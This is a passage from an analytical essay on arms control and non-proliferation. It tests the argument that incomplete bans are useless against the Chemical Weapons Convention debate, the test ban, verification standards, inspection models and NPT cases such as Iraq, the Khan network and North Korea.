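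Delay is also worth less if no defense will be developed. Bostrom acknowledges that delay does not solve the problem if attack keeps its advantage over defense however far technology advances. Delay can still give governments time to agree on stronger controls, and many people would rather have a catastrophe later than sooner.

### When Merkle is right

Merkle's claim that a 99.99 percent ban is "not effective at all" is close to true when three conditions hold. The unregulated remainder must be likely to succeed within a few years, either with its own resources or because tools outside the ban keep getting cheaper. A single success must do the full harm, and the years gained by the ban must help no one. The closest example is a germ that a small team could make from ordinary supplies, that would kill billions after one release, and that no vaccine or other preparation could stop.

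His stronger claim, that the ban makes matters worse, holds only if a working defense is possible, the ban prevents it, and the lost protection outweighs any reduction in the chance of an attack. For a germ that nothing can stop, the weaker claim holds but the stronger one doesn't, because there is no defense for the ban to prevent. Both claims fail for a weapon that takes a national industry to build and does its damage one unit at a time, if other countries remain free to work on protection.

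## How has the same reasoning been used against arms control, and how is it answered?

Most arms treaties cover weapons that take factories to make, yet their opponents have often reasoned as Merkle did. They argued that honest governments would keep a treaty, dishonest ones would not, and the honest ones would end up worse off. Most opponents also raised doubts about inspection and punishment, and some of those doubts were stronger than this argument.

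### The chemical weapons treaty in the Senate

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war, but countries could still make and store it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States signed in January 1993, bans possession too. It was due to take effect on April 29, 1997, whether or not the United States ratified it, and the Senate opened its final debate six days earlier.

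Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition to the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the debate, which the Congressional Record printed as *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), he said that the treaty was not global, was not verifiable and would not work. He said it would not affect Libya, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, the governments he most feared, and called it worse than nothing because it would give Americans a false sense of security.

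Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona made an argument closer to Merkle's in a statement that the Congressional Record printed under the same title on May 1. He predicted that countries that did not intend to make chemical weapons would adhere to the treaty, as they would have without it, and that it "will be ignored by those who choose to ignore it."

Kyl's prediction leaves out governments that would want chemical weapons only if they were cheap and easy to get. About 20 countries were then thought to have chemical weapons or to be seeking them, and presumably some were in this group. Joe Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the treaty would make the weapons harder to get, even for countries that refused to join. Members would have to report their trade in the ingredients and, after three years, stop selling some of them to nonmembers. Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana, added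 that members could not help anyone else's weapons program. Iraq had relied on foreign companies for its chemical weapons program. A treaty can restrain countries that haven't joined if they have to buy what they need from suppliers bound by it.

This works less well against people who can buy what they need in their own country. Kyl pointed out that the Aum Shinrikyo cult had made sarin in 1995 in a room 8 feet by 12, from components bought in Japan. Two gases from the First World War, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, had so many industrial uses that the treaty did not prohibit them. Lugar answered that members must pass laws making chemical weapons work a crime on their own soil, which would give the police grounds to act before an attack.

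Opponents also made Merkle's other claim, that a ban weakens those who obey it. The campaign paper *Defeat the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) warned that the treaty would "disarm the United States" while the countries most likely to use gas stayed out. But Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, and Kyl said that opponents supported this, so Secretary of State Madeleine Albright could say the treaty was about "other people's weapons, not our own." The treaty also didn't stop anyone from developing gas masks, detectors or antidotes.

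Helms had a better argument about defense. Two articles of the treaty encourage members to share protective equipment and trade in chemicals, and he feared that Iran would take American masks apart to learn how to defeat them. Governments can interpret those articles narrowly, and the objection would not apply to a ban without them. Biden also admitted that the worry about false security had "considerable force." To address it, the senators required the Secretary of Defense to keep American forces able to fight despite a chemical attack.

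That was one of 28 conditions on which Helms and Biden agreed. They disagreed on five others, including a demand that Russia and several countries with chemical weapons programs join before the United States did. This demand would have made Merkle's 100 percent a condition of ratification, and Biden objected that it held American policy hostage to other governments. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) recorded that the Senate removed all five and approved the treaty 74 to 26. Of the four governments Helms named, all but North Korea's later joined, though Syria's kept using gas after joining.

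### Would the argument abolish every law?

Albright said that refusing to outlaw chemical weapons because some countries will cheat is like having no laws because people will break them. Biden repeated her argument in the debate.

An argument "proves too much" when it also implies something its proponent knows is false. Murders continue in every country that forbids murder, yet no senator wanted to repeal the laws against it. So a rule is not pointless merely because some people will break it.

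The comparison with murder is imperfect, though, because a murderer has to worry about the police, while a government caught breaking the chemical treaty would, Kyl noted, risk losing its privileges under the treaty and, at worst, a report to the United Nations. Other countries can do more than that, but they have to decide to do so each time. Biden thought the treaty would make it easier to win support for bombing a Libyan stockpile, even if Libya never signed.

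A law against murder also takes nothing away from honest people. Opponents of gun control say that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. They object that the law takes away a means of protection, and Albright's reply doesn't refute that objection, whether or not it is right about guns. The objection had little force against the chemical weapons treaty, because the United States was already burning its chemical weapons. It has much more force against nuclear disarmament, because many governments believe that their nuclear weapons protect them.

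Albright's reply, as she put it, does not cover weakest-link harms, in which a single failure is enough to cause the full harm. Preventing a murder saves a life even if other murders still happen, but a falling murder rate would reassure nobody if any single murder killed everyone.

Even so, a law that some people break can be worth having if the crime is hard to commit. If 50 such crimes would be expected in a century without a law, one that prevents nine in ten still leaves a catastrophe almost certain. If the expected number is only one half, the same law cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 39 percent to 5 percent.

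The international limit on who may keep the smallpox virus may not be fully effective, yet hardly anyone concludes that every laboratory should be free to keep it. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are allowed to hold the virus. Nobody can rule out samples elsewhere, and in 2014 forgotten vials turned up in a government storage room in Maryland.

### Tests too small to detect

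The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. When the US Senate debated it in October 1999, opponents worried more about explosions too small to detect than about countries that refused to sign.

The treaty's monitoring network was designed to detect an underground explosion of about one kiloton, roughly a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb, anywhere in the world. A tester could also muffle the blast by setting it off inside a large cavity. The United States tried this in 1966 in a Mississippi salt dome and cut the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. Opponents concluded that Russia or China could go on testing in secret while the United States stopped.

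Whether this matters depends on what a country can learn from a very small test. A country building its first simple bomb may not need to test it. The United States had never tested the design it dropped on Hiroshima, though that bomb was so bulky that the crew had to load it from a pit beneath the plane. A beginner who wants a hydrogen bomb, or a warhead light enough for a missile, needs tests much more, and those tests are harder to hide. Experienced powers can learn something from tiny explosions, but they already have reliable weapons. The National Academy of Sciences report *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) found that nobody could count on hiding a muffled explosion of more than one or two kilotons. It also judged that secret testing under the treaty would threaten the United States less than unrestricted testing without it.

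In *Remarks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and an Exchange With Reporters* (1999), President Clinton pointed out that four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty. Senator Lugar opposed it. Two years earlier, he had told the Senate that the chemical weapons treaty deserved ratification even though it was not completely verifiable. But in his *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT* (1999), he doubted that the test ban's monitoring and penalties would stop a determined government, and he worried about keeping American warheads reliable without tests. He also regretted that the debate was rushed and "highly politicized."

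Lugar's two positions are consistent. In 1997 he asked whether a treaty's benefits outweighed its drawbacks "on balance," and the chemical treaty did not require the United States to give up any weapon it meant to keep. The test ban, however, might have weakened a deterrent the country relied on. On this point, the evidence so far favors the test ban's supporters. The United States has not conducted a nuclear test since 1992, and its weapons laboratories have reported year after year that the stockpile does not need one.

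The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. It has still not taken effect, because it requires ratification by 44 named countries and several have refused. Even so, only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since India and Pakistan did in 1998. The treaty doesn't explain all of this restraint, since it is not in force and the older nuclear powers had already learned a great deal from about 2,000 tests. But the restraint didn't depend on detecting every small explosion.

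### How much cheating is tolerable?

The people who design inspections stopped aiming for perfection long before these debates. Seymour Melman, who directed a study of inspection for disarmament at Columbia University in the 1950s, wrote that flawless inspection was neither attainable nor necessary.

Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviet Union for several presidents, gave the best-known statement of how much verification a treaty needs when he testified to the Senate in 1988. He said a treaty is effectively verifiable if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side any benefit from it. Under this standard of *effective verification*, inspectors can miss cheating that is too small to matter, and the speed of detection is as important as its accuracy. If a cheat needs two years to build something useful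 and its rivals need one year to respond, inspectors have one year to detect the cheating.

Nitze's standard also gives opponents of a treaty something definite to dispute, such as how many hidden missiles would matter or how long a response would take. Without it, they can reject any treaty because someone might hide something. In a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the physicist Allan Krass warned that people sometimes complain about verification as a cover for opposing an agreement, though he thought most proposals also raised genuine worries. Biden suspected Helms of something similar because, as far as Biden knew, Helms had never voted for an arms control agreement.

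The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, has set numerical goals based on the idea. Its inspectors try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, rather than account for every gram. They aim to detect the loss about as fast as the material could be converted for use in a bomb.

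| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert it for a bomb | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | same as plutonium | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

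The system makes good sense for low-enriched uranium, because inspectors have a fair chance of raising the alarm before there is a bomb. It is much weaker for plutonium metal, which a government could finish converting in ten days, because inspectors aim to notice within a month.

The quantities may also be too large. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that skilled designers could make a small bomb with about a kilogram of plutonium, and that the agency should cut its figures to an eighth. At large plants, even 99 percent accuracy can fall well short of effective verification because the amount that matters is so small. A factory that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from spent fuel could lose track of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, through measurement errors of 1 percent,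 so inspectors there also depend on cameras, seals and their own presence.

### What happens after detection?

The strategist Fred Iklé thought that the experts of his day paid too much attention to catching violators and too little to what would happen next. He made this case in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation study, and in the 1961 article "After Detection—What?" He argued that a government that expects to get caught will still cheat if it thinks it can discourage, avoid or put up with the response.

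He considered several possible responses. World opinion might turn against the violator. The injured country might react politically, or it might rearm until it was back where it would have been without the treaty. It might also go further and leave the violator worse off than before. This last response matters because a violator that fears only rearmament may lose nothing by cheating, and it has a head start in the meantime.

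Kyl cited Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s. Diplomats met afterward to discuss this breach of the Geneva Protocol, but they could not agree even to name Iraq in their statement, though the evidence was beyond dispute. Kyl asked why governments that would not punish the use of gas would punish mere possession on weaker evidence.

The record is more mixed than Kyl's example suggests. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021) compared four cases in which other governments responded to a violation. Germany broke the disarmament clauses of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War and was rearming openly by 1935. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. The United States found it in 1983 and kept demanding its removal, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted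 the violation and agreed to tear it down. Sanctions and inspections led Iraq to end its weapons programs after 1991, but the United States did not believe they had ended and invaded in 2003. North Korea went ahead and tested a nuclear bomb.

In all four cases other governments found out or had strong suspicions, yet the outcomes differed widely. A ban can fail even when every violation is detected, if nobody acts. This is a real weakness in treaties, but it has little to do with how small the unregulated remainder is. A ban that misses many small violations can still survive if governments respond firmly to the large ones.

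### From a few weapons to none

The amount of cheating that matters also depends on how many weapons the treaty allows. Suppose one of two rivals secretly keeps 50 warheads above the limit. If each is allowed 1,000, the extra 50 give it a 5 percent advantage, which is hardly worth the risk. If each is allowed 10, it has six times as many as its rival. If each is allowed none, it has 50 and its rival has none.

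For this reason, deeper cuts need tighter inspection. Arms controllers call this relationship the Wiesner curve, after Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. In an essay in *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, Wiesner argued that absolute security was impossible and urged both sides to accept some risk and look for arrangements "less dangerous than the accelerating arms race". His partial solution to hidden weapons was to let each side keep a secure force of missiles. A few concealed bombs would then be of little use, since their owner would still face retaliation. Wiesner also hoped inspection would become easier as disarmament went on, because countries with few weapons would have fewer military secrets to protect.

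The last step in nuclear disarmament, from a few weapons to none, is the hardest. In January 2007 four elder statesmen, including the former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, called for a world without nuclear weapons, and President Obama endorsed the goal in 2009. The economist Thomas Schelling, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on conflict and cooperation, was struck by how few people asked whether such a world would be safer. His paper *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009) gave reasons to think it would not be.

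Schelling began with what it means to "have" the bomb. Switzerland, he wrote, doesn't really have an army, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. In the same way, a disarmed nuclear power would still have its scientists, laboratories and experience. The useful question is how many weapons it could produce, and how soon. The United States needed about five years to build its first bombs, but he thought a country with India's experience might need a few weeks or less.

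A government could also cheat. Schelling noted that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. He expected any responsible government to keep some for an emergency and to assume that other governments were doing the same.

The arithmetic supports him on this, and shows that Merkle's percentage is a poor guide to safety for nuclear material. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world has roughly 1,250 tons of highly enriched uranium and 550 tons of separated plutonium. If inspectors accounted for 99.99 percent of it, the missing 0.01 percent would be about 180 kilograms, enough for about 11 bombs by the Atomic Energy Agency's figures.

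But concealment is only part of the case, as Bollfrass (2009) recognized when discussing the essay in *Freezer Burn, Part II*. Schelling's main fear was *breakout*, in which a country leaves or breaks the ban and builds weapons before others can respond. This could happen even if every country had fully obeyed the ban until then. At the first sign of a major war, each government would expect its rivals to start rebuilding, and so would try to start first. Whoever finished first could bomb the others' laboratories or demand their surrender. Schelling concluded that this would be "a nervous world," in which every former nuclear power kept plans for rapid rearmament and targets picked out in advance.

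Jonathan Schell had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts in *The Abolition* (1984). If every former nuclear power could rebuild quickly, he argued, none could gain much by breaking the ban, since its victims would soon be able to strike back. Schelling allowed for this kind of deterrence too, but thought the race to rebuild would be too dangerous to rely on it. Who was right depends on details that neither man could settle, such as whether a country with a lead of three weeks and five bombs could find and destroy all its rivals' workshops. It probably couldn't if they were scattered and well hidden.

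Schelling also compared the nervous world he expected after nuclear disarmament with the calmer world of 2009, when he saw no sign of a nuclear arms race among the existing powers. That comparison is weaker now, because China has since begun a major nuclear buildup and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons has expired. A race to build the first few bombs would be frightening, but today's arsenals could destroy far more within hours.

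This reasoning still allows for partial limits. Schelling thought that drastic reductions made sense, but he objected to eliminating the last few dozen weapons. Contrary to what Merkle's slogan suggests, a treaty that leaves some nuclear weapons in place may be safer than one that eliminates nearly all of them and tries to eliminate the rest.

### Why agreements are rare

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, doubted that arms control could work at all between enemies. In *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), he argued that countries need limits on their weapons because they are hostile to each other, but that the same hostility prevents them from agreeing on limits worth having. Once they become friendly, in his view, they can agree easily but no longer need to.

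Gray's thesis is in some ways stronger than Merkle's, since it doesn't depend on an unregulated 0.01 percent. It holds that the countries that escape control are the ones the treaty was meant to restrain. Dodge (2026) restates the thesis in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, which has a foreword by the nuclear strategist Keith Payne that draws on Gray. Dodge argues that the United States keeps even to the "spirit" of its treaties while its adversaries ignore them when convenient. She notes, for example, that the Soviet Union rapidly expanded its strategic warheads after the agreements of 1972.

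In that example, the Soviet Union was mostly exploiting what the agreement allowed, not cheating. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads, so both sides put more warheads on each missile. A treaty with better terms might have stopped this, although Gray would have replied that Moscow would never have signed one.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, offers another explanation. They note that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, although rivals who cut back equally could have kept the same balance of power for less. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they don't, because a country can prove its good faith by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that the inspections themselves are an obstacle, because an inspector who checks a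 base for banned missiles also sees how to attack it.

In their model, one country might arm in secret and another watches it. Leaving out a small discount for the future, the first country will keep its word if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other party detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded, G is the gain from the new weapons, k is the cost of the effort, and S is the total saving the deal makes possible. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the reward a cheater risks losing, either because its effort is detected or because it succeeds and the new weapons become known.

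As an invented example, let λ be 0.1, k be 1, S be 10 and G be 50. The deal then holds if the chance of detection is at least one in three. If the weapons are twice as valuable, so that G is 100, the chance has to be about 89 percent. It never needs to be 100 percent, because both sides value the saving. But if the country under inspection can safely reveal only enough for a 60 percent chance of detection, because revealing more would show its rival enough to attack, the deal is possible when G is 50 but not when G is 100.

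Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three different periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspaper readers could count while they were under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to admit any, partly because they would have found how few supplies it had. In the Cold War, the agreements of 1972 became possible after the two sides could count missile silos by satellite. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because the missiles were mobile. American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The final version allowed much less inspection. It included a sensor at one Soviet plant that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of the others.

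In one of their cases, Iraq had stopped its weapons programs by 1996 but still blocked inspectors from Saddam Hussein's palaces and from the security service that protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, so he had good reason to fear what inspectors would learn. American officials took his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons.

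On Coe and Vaynman's account, an inspection can be both too weak and too intrusive, because it may reveal too little to catch a cheat but too much about something else. This also settles a quarrel from the 1997 debate, when Biden and Lugar complained that opponents attacked the chemical inspections on both grounds, as if the two were incompatible.

The rivalries they study account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries, but the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of that spending. Governments also arm to please generals, create jobs or impress their own citizens, and the model leaves most of this out. Still, the model fits Gray's hard cases fairly well. Great powers that distrusted each other limited battleships, and the United States and the Soviet Union reached the 1972 agreements during the Vietnam War. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online security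 magazine, found that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as in better ones.

Gray is still partly right, because hostility makes openness more dangerous. A friendly inspector who notices a weak spot is no threat. The 1987 treaty was also partly due to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose government overruled its own military on inspections. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, gives such changes more weight. According to the New Books Network's summary (2026), it argues that uncertainty created by new leaders or unrest at home can make agreements between adversaries possible.

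### Limits on weapons that do not exist yet

Starting early is one way to improve the odds. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann applied this idea to Joy and Merkle's subject in *Military Nanotechnology* (2006). He mostly set aside gray goo and looked at what armies might build within a couple of decades. He proposed banning very small missiles, most small mobile robots, and metal-free firearms that detectors would miss. He also wanted a ten-year moratorium on non-medical body implants for soldiers.

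Altmann called this preventive arms control. It means assessing a technology before armies adopt it and limiting only those military uses that would make war more likely, weaken existing treaties or endanger civilians. Civilian research can continue. His main argument is that limits are easier to agree on before a weapon exists, when no army has plans that depend on it, no company earns money from it, and no country has to give up a lead. Governments had done this successfully in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently before anyone had used them widely.

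Preventive limits also avoid the worst part of Merkle's objection, since a ban on tiny armed robots still lets laboratories study defenses against them. But such limits do not make inspection easier. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, small weapons that resemble civilian products need the most intrusive inspections, because a cheater could make them almost anywhere. Altmann accepted that his limits would require giving inspectors wide access to laboratories and factories. Governments may find such a ban easiest to agree on when they know least about how to check it.

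## Did the states that got nuclear weapons defeat non-proliferation?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968, long after the time for preventive limits on nuclear weapons had passed. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested bombs. China's first test, in 1964, surprised both superpowers. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, that shock led them to create the treaty together.

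The treaty is a bargain between unequal parties. Only the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, so the list can never grow. They may keep their weapons, but they promise not to give them to anyone and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

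By Merkle's standard, non-proliferation was hopeless from the start. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Even if every other country keeps its promise, the ban holds in only about 95 percent of the world's states, where slightly more than half of its people live. But most of that gap is deliberate, because the treaty exempts five of the nine. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that the world had roughly 12,000 warheads, and about 96 percent of them belonged to those five.

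### Kennedy's forecast and today's count

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told a news conference that there could be "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear powers in the 1970s. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons.

The number of countries that could have built a bomb is a better baseline for judging the treaty than Kennedy's 25. He was describing a possibility, and he had reason to stress the danger because he was trying to win support for a ban on nuclear tests. The difference between 25 and nine therefore doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. CSIS counts dozens of countries with enough money, science and engineering to build a bomb. Most have never tried, and several of those that did gave up.

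| Route | Countries |
|---|---|
| Tested before 1967, exempt under the treaty | United States, Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France, China |
| Never joined, built weapons | India, Israel, Pakistan |
| Joined, left, then tested | North Korea |
| Built weapons, dismantled them, then joined | South Africa |
| Inherited Soviet weapons, gave them up | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
| Worked toward weapons as members, without getting them | Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria, Taiwan and, by most Western accounts, Iran |
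| Explored weapons and stopped before joining | Argentina, Brazil, Sweden, Switzerland |

South Africa had secretly built six simple uranium bombs by the end of the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk then had them taken apart, as Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and white rule was coming to an end. The treaty caused none of these changes. South Africa joined it in 1991, and de Klerk told the world about the bombs in 1993. Membership gave the country a way to prove that the bombs were gone, because inspectors could check its uranium against its production records.

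Ukraine is one of the strongest cases for the complaint that states that show restraint end up worse off. It inherited about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads and had sent them all to Russia by 1996. In exchange it received, among other things, assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine did not give up a working deterrent, because Moscow had always controlled the launch codes, but it had the engineers to make one eventually.

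### Iraq before 1991

Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969 and later cheated. In 1981, Israel bombed a research reactor that Iraq had bought from France. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret, on a much larger scale. German engineers sold it designs and parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. But Iraq's main method used giant electromagnets, as the Manhattan Project had. The United States had abandoned that method after the war because it was slow and used huge amounts of power. It appealed to Iraq because local factories could make much of the equipment, so fewer foreign suppliers would notice or refuse to sell.

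The inspectors missed all of this. They regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site but checked only the material Iraq had declared, and some of the secret work was going on in nearby buildings.

According to CSIS, investigators found a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and experts later concluded that the country might have been less than a year from a test. These figures overstate what Iraq's engineers had achieved. Nearly all of that uranium was fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors, and the IAEA knew about it. Iraq's own machines had produced very little enriched uranium, and it was well below weapons grade. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein's government began a crash program to seize the reactor fuel for a single bomb, but it had no quick way to make a second.

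After roughly two decades and billions of dollars, Iraq was close to having one bomb, made from uranium supplied by other countries. It might have succeeded if the war over Kuwait had not interrupted the work, and the treaty's defenders can't credit the treaty with that interruption.

The IAEA changed its methods afterward. It had mainly checked that countries were not diverting the nuclear material they declared, and it then also began to look for hidden plants and stockpiles. A supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, gives inspectors more information and wider access. According to CSIS, 133 countries have concluded one. Syria had not, and the agency largely missed a reactor there that Israel destroyed in 2007.

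### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of the firms that made the parts. Pakistan had decided in 1972 to seek a bomb, after losing a war with India. It could probably assemble one by the second half of the 1980s, and it tested several in May 1998.

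Pakistan never joined the treaty, but it still lost foreign supplies and aid because of efforts to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. Canada cut off fuel and parts for its power reactor in 1976, and France backed out of selling it a plant to extract plutonium. The United States ended most aid in 1979, but restored it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union, which had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. It cut off the aid again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left. China had meanwhile given Pakistan a tested bomb design and, according to A. Q. Khan, enough enriched uranium for two weapons.

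Khan then became a supplier himself. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It used workshops and middlemen in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia, and moved much of its trade through Dubai. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port. Libya gave up its weapons program that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

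Libya began trying to get a bomb in the 1970s. It had oil money, thousands of centrifuge parts and the drawings for a warhead, yet it never got beyond small test assemblies of centrifuges. Enriching uranium also takes people who can balance the machines, run them for months and fix them when they break, and Libya had too few such people.

Khan's network shows how people can get around a ban by using the activities it allows. Khan took his designs from a legal civilian industry, and many of his suppliers were ordinary European engineering firms. This supports Joy's belief that the unregulated remainder mostly copies the work of others. But Joy's remedy would have had to be broad enough to ban civilian enrichment in order to remove what Khan stole, and the treaty expressly protects civilian nuclear technology.

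### North Korea

North Korea came closest to doing what Merkle predicted. The Soviet Union had given it a research reactor and trained its scientists. North Korea then built a larger reactor at Yongbyon, using a British design from the 1950s that was no longer secret. The Yongbyon reactor started up in 1986, a few months after North Korea joined the treaty. When the first full inspections began in 1992, chemical analysis showed that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it had admitted.

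North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium work in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors that would be harder to misuse. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret enrichment effort that used Khan's technology. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Its first test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, but by 2017 it had tested a weapon of more than 100 kilotons.

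North Korea is a clear defeat for the treaty, since inspectors caught it and it got the bomb anyway. But the 1994 freeze delayed it by eight years and had a lasting effect in keeping its arsenal smaller. At the time, North Korea was building two much bigger reactors, which it never finished. Together they could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 warheads, and the two reactors might have produced enough plutonium for that many in little more than a year.

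North Korea's people also suffered heavily for its nuclear program. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions after the first nuclear test and tightened them sharply in 2016 and 2017, when it banned exports of coal, textiles and seafood. By South Korean estimates, North Korea's recorded exports fell by about 90 percent between 2016 and 2018. The government kept its weapons, but the sanctions may work better as a warning to countries with more trade to lose.

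### Why the bomb takes longer than it used to

In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans compared nuclear weapons projects launched before and after 1970. All seven countries that launched one before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched one after 1970, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. The effort model in an earlier section would predict the opposite, since computers, machine tools and published physics had made the task easier.

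Hymans attributed the slower pace of nuclear weapons projects after the NPT took effect in 1970 mostly to bad management rather than to the treaty. Many of the later projects belonged to dictators who bullied their scientists and demanded quick results. Export controls and secrecy surely slowed this work as well, as Iraq's electromagnets suggest. The states that started later also tended to be poorer and less industrialized, so they would probably have been slower even without restrictions.

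### Fuhrmann and Lupu's test

The usual objection to crediting the treaty is that countries join because they don't want the bomb. The political scientist Richard Betts called the treaty an effect of non-proliferation, not a cause. Others say the treaty "screens" countries without constraining them.

An invented example shows how simply comparing treaty members with nonmembers could mislead. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 are tempted. All 80 uninterested countries join a treaty, along with 10 of the tempted ones. The treaty has no effect, so half of the tempted countries in each group start weapons programs. That is 5 of the 90 members, or about 6 percent, and 5 of the 10 nonmembers, or 50 percent. A researcher who compared the two rates would wrongly conclude that membership cut the risk to one-ninth.

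Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this bias in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), using yearly data on which countries belonged to the NPT and which pursued nuclear weapons. They estimated how inclined each government was to join from its record of joining other treaties and from characteristics such as its security situation. They then compared members with nonmembers that had seemed about equally likely to join. In the invented example, this would mean comparing tempted members with tempted nonmembers, and the treaty's apparent effect would vanish. In the real data, members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded that the treaty had played an important part in limiting their spread.

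According to CSIS's summary, they suggested two reasons. Inspections produce information, which makes cheating riskier. Membership also creates a domestic lobby for compliance, because the people who run a country's nuclear power plants stand to lose foreign fuel and equipment if their government is caught cheating.

The direction of this result is more believable than any estimate of its size. Only about a dozen countries have pursued the bomb since 1970, so reclassifying two or three of them could change the estimate a lot. The method also adjusts only for differences that researchers can measure, and a record of signing environmental or trade treaties may reveal little about what a dictator secretly wants. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that 13 quantitative studies of the question have reached varying results, and asks whether statistics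 can settle it.

Some likely errors would make the treaty look less effective than it is. A government might join as cover for a weapons program, which would count against the treaty even if inspections later slowed the program. The treaty may also restrain countries that never joined. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of sensitive equipment. If such rules slow members and nonmembers alike, comparing the two groups will not show the benefit.

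### Alliances, pressure and lack of interest

*Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* sorts the explanations for nuclear restraint into five groups: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that come with a treaty, and domestic politics. The treaty itself is central to only two of these, norms and benefits.

The security explanation fits West Germany and Japan, which could have built bombs but relied on the American promise to defend them. Britain and France had the same promise and built bombs anyway, so the explanation doesn't fit them.

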